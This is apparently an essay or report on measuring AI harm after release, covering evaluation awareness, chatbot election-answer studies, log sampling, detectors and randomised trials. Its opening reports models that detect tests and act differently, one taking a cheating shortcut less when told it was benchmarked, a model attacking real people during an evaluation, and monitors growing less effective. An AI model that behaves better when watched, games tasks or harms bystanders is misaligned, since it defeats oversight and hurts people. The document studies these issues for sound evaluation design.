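Testing before release is a weaker substitute for data from use if models behave differently when tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to think they might. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

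That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. The score was high enough to suggest that it had in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

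cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse, and by how much, nobody can correct the test results for it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

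This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that simply mentioning an evaluation makes no significant difference. The line in peralice's experiment also gave a hint of what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the purpose does matter. The models and tasks differed too. peralice calls the result tentative. It comes from one environment and one prompt change, which peralice picked as the most telling of those in an earlier post.

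A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse if it decides that no real person can get hurt. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid.

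The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief about the test can't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model may have detected the test and changed its behaviour in response. Some models behave better in use than in tests, as OpenAI's six did. The only way to tell whether a particular model behaves better or worse in use is to compare its behaviour in both settings.

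Data from use have a related weakness, because developers often rely on one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. According to AISI, several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful actions by one model but only 40 percent by its successor. If both models caused harm equally often, the monitor would find half as many real cases for the newer one, making it look safer.

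### Testing chatbots from outside

Researchers without access to logs can still ask a chatbot questions and check the answers. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this before the US midterm elections in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. They asked six chatbots about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026.

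Three quarters of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, for instance about registration or postal voting. The researchers wrote the correct answers beforehand, using official sources. An AI model checked the responses for possible errors, and seven analysts then graded them.

In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. Another 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. Several of these findings are usable because they concern named models and developers could act on them, for example by improving answers in Spanish.

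The comparison between chatbots is less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the ordinary English questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 percent. With 150 such questions per model, chance could easily explain that difference. The researchers also asked each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time.

They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which companies use to build their own products. These may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards in the public apps. A developer could therefore dismiss a bad result by arguing that its app does better, and the study couldn't show whether that was true. The researchers had to question the sixth model, Muse Spark, by hand through Meta's public chatbot, which makes its 61 percent hard to compare with the other results.

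Researchers sometimes have to test a model through a developer interface instead of the chatbot itself. In an earlier study of election answers, AlgorithmWatch used developer interfaces for Gemini and two older GPT models because the companies' technical limits prevented it from collecting the chatbots' answers automatically. Testing chatbots by hand avoids those limits but is slow, and the product may change before the study is over. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of another study, Google AI suddenly started answering election questions with links only.

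Even testing a perfect copy of the public app wouldn't show how often voters get wrong answers, because that depends on what they ask. de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where mistakes were more likely. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones wrong. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 15.5 percent. If nine in ten questions from real voters are easy, they would get wrong answers only 3.9 percent of the time. To estimate the rate for real voters, a researcher would need to know what they asked, and the developers have those records.

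## A study design for frontier models that would be informative

A law could give an independent evaluator access to the records that only developers have now. The evaluator could then estimate how often a released model does a specific kind of harm. Earlier studies suggest eight rules:

1. The regulator chooses the question and the measure. Researchers could compare New York's bias audits because the law prescribes one ratio, but each large platform in the EU rates risks on its own scale.
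2. The law covers every service with more than a set number of users. The EU publishes a list of the platforms it covers on this basis, whereas nobody knows how many employers New York's hiring law covers.
3. Every record names the model version. Medical device reports that leave it out may describe software no longer in use.
4. The evaluator draws conversations at random from the developer's logs, in a secure setting. The FTC's study of credit reports depended on volunteers, but sampling logs doesn't.
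5. People check the results of any automatic detector. The usual accuracy measure for the PATTERN prison score looked fine despite errors in the code.
6. The regulator assigns the evaluator and pays it from a common fund. Pollution auditors in Gujarat filed far fewer false reports under such rules, combined with random re-checks.
7. The regulator sets thresholds for action before anyone sees the results. New York's hiring law has none.
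8. The results go into a central public archive. FDA's recall database let several teams study AI medical devices, but New York has no central collection of its audits.

### Turning a worry into a number

A study needs a more specific question than "Is this chatbot safe?" *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. For example, a regulator could count the conversations each quarter in which people in the US ask a chatbot about their health and get advice that doctors would judge dangerous. Dividing that count by all US health conversations in that quarter gives the rate. The regulator would also have to define dangerous advice, with examples, so that two evaluators count the same cases.

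Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data developers collect after release.

If companies choose the method, seemingly technical decisions can determine what a study finds. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, says in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source can corroborate the companies' usage reports. Her project combined seven sets of conversations that users had agreed to share. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that a filter Anthropic uses to focus on work would remove 48 percent of conversations, especially personal and sensitive ones. A study of health advice that started with this filter could miss many relevant conversations.

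The number of users is a crude guide to risk, but it is easy to check. A threshold based on it would also cover popular models trained with too little computing power to fall under the laws on frontier models. It could still miss a small service for vulnerable people, so the regulator would need the power to add individual services.

Recording the model version should be easy, because people who use their legal right to request their ChatGPT data already receive the name of the model used, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes. But a developer can change the safeguards around a model without renaming it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers sometimes swap in weaker models without notice when their systems are overloaded. It recommends tying audit results to the version, the safety settings and the way people access the model, and automatically downgrading the results after a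 material change.

### Sampling real conversations

Simple random sampling wastes effort when harm is rare, because nearly every sampled conversation will be harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this when it estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples more of the content that many people see or that looks risky, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

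The same method would work for a chatbot. Suppose it has 1 million health conversations in a quarter, and a detector rates 10,000 of them as risky. The evaluator reads 2,000 of the risky conversations and 2,000 of the other 990,000. Each risky conversation in the sample then represents 5, and each of the others represents 495. If the evaluator finds dangerous advice in 200 of the risky conversations and one of the others, the estimated total is

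200 × 5 + 1 × 495 = 1,495

or 0.15 percent of health conversations. Without the weights, the rate would seem to be 201 out of 4,000, or 5 percent. A third of the estimate comes from a single conversation, though, so the evaluator should report a wide margin of error or read more of the conversations that the detector rated safe.

Pinterest has used its system daily for over a year. An AI model labels the samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as using only people. The resulting rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a regulator that relied on complaints would probably miss much of the harmful content. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so the paper shows that the method is practical but not how much harmful content people see.

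Chat logs are more private than posts on Pinterest. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise, the groups were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company.

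The pilot also shows why somebody has to read a few conversations. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't check the originals to catch this. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but people use Claude differently, and some questions that had worked in the test failed on the real conversations. In a legally required study, a few vetted raters should be able to read conversations with the names removed, on secured computers, and take away only the counts.

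### Checking the detector by hand

Raters need to read a random sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. For example, in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people read 4,800 discussions that an AI model had labelled non-toxic and a second automatic check had not flagged. Four were toxic, or 0.083 percent, with a plausible range of 0.023 to 0.213 percent. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, so even thousands of readings may give only a rough idea of how many cases a detector misses.

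A detector's high rate of agreement with people can mislead if the sample isn't random. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), AI labels for signs of psychological risk agreed with a human's 92.4 percent of the time. But the study used only one human rater and a sample chosen to include enough rare cases, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the labels would be in ordinary use. Pinterest avoids the sampling problem by drawing some of its checks from the same random sample as its main estimate. Because even experts often disagree about chatbot answers, at least two raters should judge each conversation, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree.

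### Independence, thresholds and publication

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning about letting companies choose their auditors. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay AI auditors. It also says auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A regulator could go further and treat a refusal the same as crossing a threshold, so that the company would gain nothing by hiding a bad result.

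Thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose the law requires action if more than 0.10 percent of health conversations contain dangerous advice, and the evaluator finds 60 cases in 50,000. The estimate is 0.12 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.15 percent. The regulator could order a larger sample. If that turned up 240 cases in 200,000, the range would narrow to about 0.105 to 0.135 percent, and the developer would have to act.

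The regulator should also track the total number of cases. If the rate of dangerous advice falls from 0.10 to 0.06 percent while health conversations grow from 10 million to 30 million, cases rise from 10,000 to 18,000. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating" because the safeguards seem to be improving, even though the number of cases is rising.

Each entry in the archive should list the number of cases, the number of conversations, the model version, the detector's error rates and the margin of error. Old entries should stay online.

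### Telling a safeguard's effect from a change in users

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard in June, and the rate of dangerous advice halves by August. The safeguard may have worked, or students who ask risky questions about drugs may have stopped using the chatbot over the summer. In 2025, OpenAI reported improvements in sensitive conversations but didn't describe a comparison group, so readers can't rule out that a change in users explains them.

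Random assignment solves this. The developer gives the safeguard to some randomly chosen accounts first and to the others later. Both groups go through the same summer, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the safeguard.

Companies already run such trials in live services. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba gave an AI system to randomly chosen customer service workers for 17 days in August 2024, then to everyone else the day after the trial ended. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT.

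If a developer can't assign a safeguard account by account, it could release the safeguard to regions in random order. In the first month, the regions that don't have it yet show what would have happened without it. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of AI adoption across a company's branches, warns that the standard analysis of staggered releases can be biased when the effect differs between groups or changes over time. One remedy is to compare each region only with regions that don't have the safeguard yet.

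*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems that are specific to AI, including model updates during the study and people in the comparison group getting the AI some other way. Because of the first problem, the developer should give both groups any update that isn't being tested at the same time. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers register their sample size and outcome measures beforehand, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

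### How many conversations a comparison needs

Let *p*₁ be the rate of dangerous advice without the safeguard and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of conversations needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that a useless safeguard has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 0.10 percent from 0.05 percent, the evaluator needs

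2.8² × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

conversations per group. About 47 of them would contain dangerous advice in the group without the safeguard, and about 24 in the group with it.

Detector errors and repeat users raise the number. This table assumes a detector that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations.

| Who identifies dangerous advice | Conversations per group, one per user | Conversations per group, ten per user |
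|---|---|---|
| Perfect raters, who read everything | 47,000 | 89,000 |
| The detector alone | 157,000 | 298,000 |
| The detector, with people checking every flag | 59,000 | 112,000 |

A study that uses the detector alone needs over three times as many conversations as one with perfect raters, because false alarms in both groups obscure the difference between them. Having people check the flagged conversations removes most of that problem. With one conversation per user, they would have to read only about 190 in total.

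The last column is higher because ten conversations with one person provide less information than ten with different people. The evaluator has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *r* is how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The multiplier could be higher for some harms, because Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

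The calculation also assumes that the detector works equally well in both groups. If the safeguard made dangerous advice subtler, the detector might miss more of it, and the safeguard would seem more effective than it was. Raters should therefore check unflagged conversations from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

With ten conversations per user and people checking the flags, the two groups need about 224,000 conversations in total. This is manageable, since each team in Anthropic's pilot analysed slightly more.

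### Finding out what happened to users

Because chat logs seldom show what people did next, the evaluator could survey a random sample of users from both groups a few weeks later and, with their consent, link their answers to their conversations. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to usage data from over 4,000 ChatGPT users, but warned that people chose whether to respond.

Fewer people may agree to share their chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, but only 237 of them provided their chat histories. Random assignment helps only if similar people drop out of both groups, which the evaluator can partly check from the logs.

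Reports that people volunteer can show researchers what to measure next, although they can't be used to estimate how common a harm is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) searches social media posts for new kinds of harm and finds examples such as grief over AI companions that companies had shut down.

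The evaluator could also link consenting users to hospital or fraud records, much as the Federal Reserve linked credit records to Social Security data. A third party could do the matching and return only group totals. But many people don't give chatbots their real names, and chatbots rarely appear in hospital records.

Serious outcomes also have many other causes, so a safeguard may change them only slightly. If one user in 1,000 went to hospital for a relevant reason and the safeguard prevented 5 percent of these visits, the study would need about 6 million consenting users per group, by the same formula. Linking records is therefore more realistic for common outcomes, such as small losses to fraud.

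### Who has proposed parts of this design

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) called for governments to measure how people deploy AI and what effects it has. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop turned this idea into a list of data that governments could request, such as numbers of users and anonymised chats shared with consent. They wanted governments to link data on use with data on harm. They also warned that companies may look less hard for misuse if they must report it, which is a good reason to have an outsider look for it.

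*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, proposes broader audits that would verify companies' claims about safety and security, including the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company. Auditors would sample logs at random as one way to catch companies that withhold information. These audits would cover dangers that a sample of public conversations misses, but the public wouldn't necessarily learn from them how often a model does harm.

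Other proposals would expand incident reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that the EU require reports of all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that broader reporting duties may increase the burden on companies and authorities. If random samples were used to estimate failure rates, incident reports could serve mainly to identify new kinds of failure.

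Incident databases are a poor source of rates. Mengesha and colleagues searched one for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people, so almost all of the increase must come from the other six, such as one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

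Other proposals would open company data to researchers. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) argued for this because people mostly talk to chatbots in private, whereas researchers can observe much of social media. The EU's experience with platforms suggests that a right to apply for access isn't enough. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data, and that researchers may not know enough about non-public data to specify what they need. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that researchers often need data to win funding, but need funding to complete the data application. An assigned evaluator with a budget and permanent access would avoid these problems, though independent researchers would still be better at asking questions the regulator hadn't thought of.

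### Objections the design can mostly answer

Trade secrets are a manageable problem because an evaluator can calculate a rate of harm without seeing a model's weights or code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends anonymising logs and restricting who can see them. In August 2026, the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially and that no safety score was published. The law would have to require publication of the score, which it could do without exposing the company's secrets.

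The cost is also reasonable for a service with tens of millions of users. If two doctors each read 20,000 unflagged conversations at five minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 3,300 hours and cost about $330,000 at $100 an hour. This is close to the estimated price of the most basic audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Secure access and privacy reviews would add to the cost, and Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive.

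Making users wait for a safeguard is harder to defend, but in the example with ten conversations per user and people checking the flags, only about 11,000 users would have to wait. Everyone else could get the safeguard immediately. If the safeguard worked as hoped, the wait would cause about 56 extra conversations with dangerous advice.

That is a real drawback, so developers shouldn't randomise a fix whose benefit is obvious, and the evaluator should stop a trial early if the difference is large. But safeguards can cause harm too. A chatbot that refuses every question about overdoses might leave someone without urgent advice, and a developer that releases such a safeguard to everyone at once may never find out about the harm.

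### Objections it answers only in part

Researchers can keep people anonymous in a random sample of conversations, but if they ask for consent, they lose those who refuse. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that anonymity and consent both affect whether people consider sharing chatbot data acceptable. Removing names, limiting the number of raters and auditing the privacy protections, as Imperial College London did for Anthropic's pilot, would reduce the intrusion. Strangers would still read some very personal conversations, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the findings justify that.

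Developers could also tune their models to score well on the measure. If the law counted only dangerous health advice, a chatbot could score perfectly by refusing to discuss health. The evaluator should also count refusals of reasonable questions, and the regulator should change some of the test questions each year.

A dishonest developer might delete bad conversations from its logs. The evaluator could hold a few hundred conversations through ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the logs, but this wouldn't catch a developer that deleted only the worst conversations with real users. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

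Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no central log of their use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out that cloud companies and app developers that host these models still receive usage data, so the law could cover the large hosts. It couldn't cover people who run a model on their own computers, possibly after removing its safeguards.

This design cannot measure very rare harms. Even perfect raters would have to read about 4.7 million conversations per group to tell a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000. No feasible sample could estimate how often a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so regulators would still need pre-release tests, security audits and incident reports for such risks. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.
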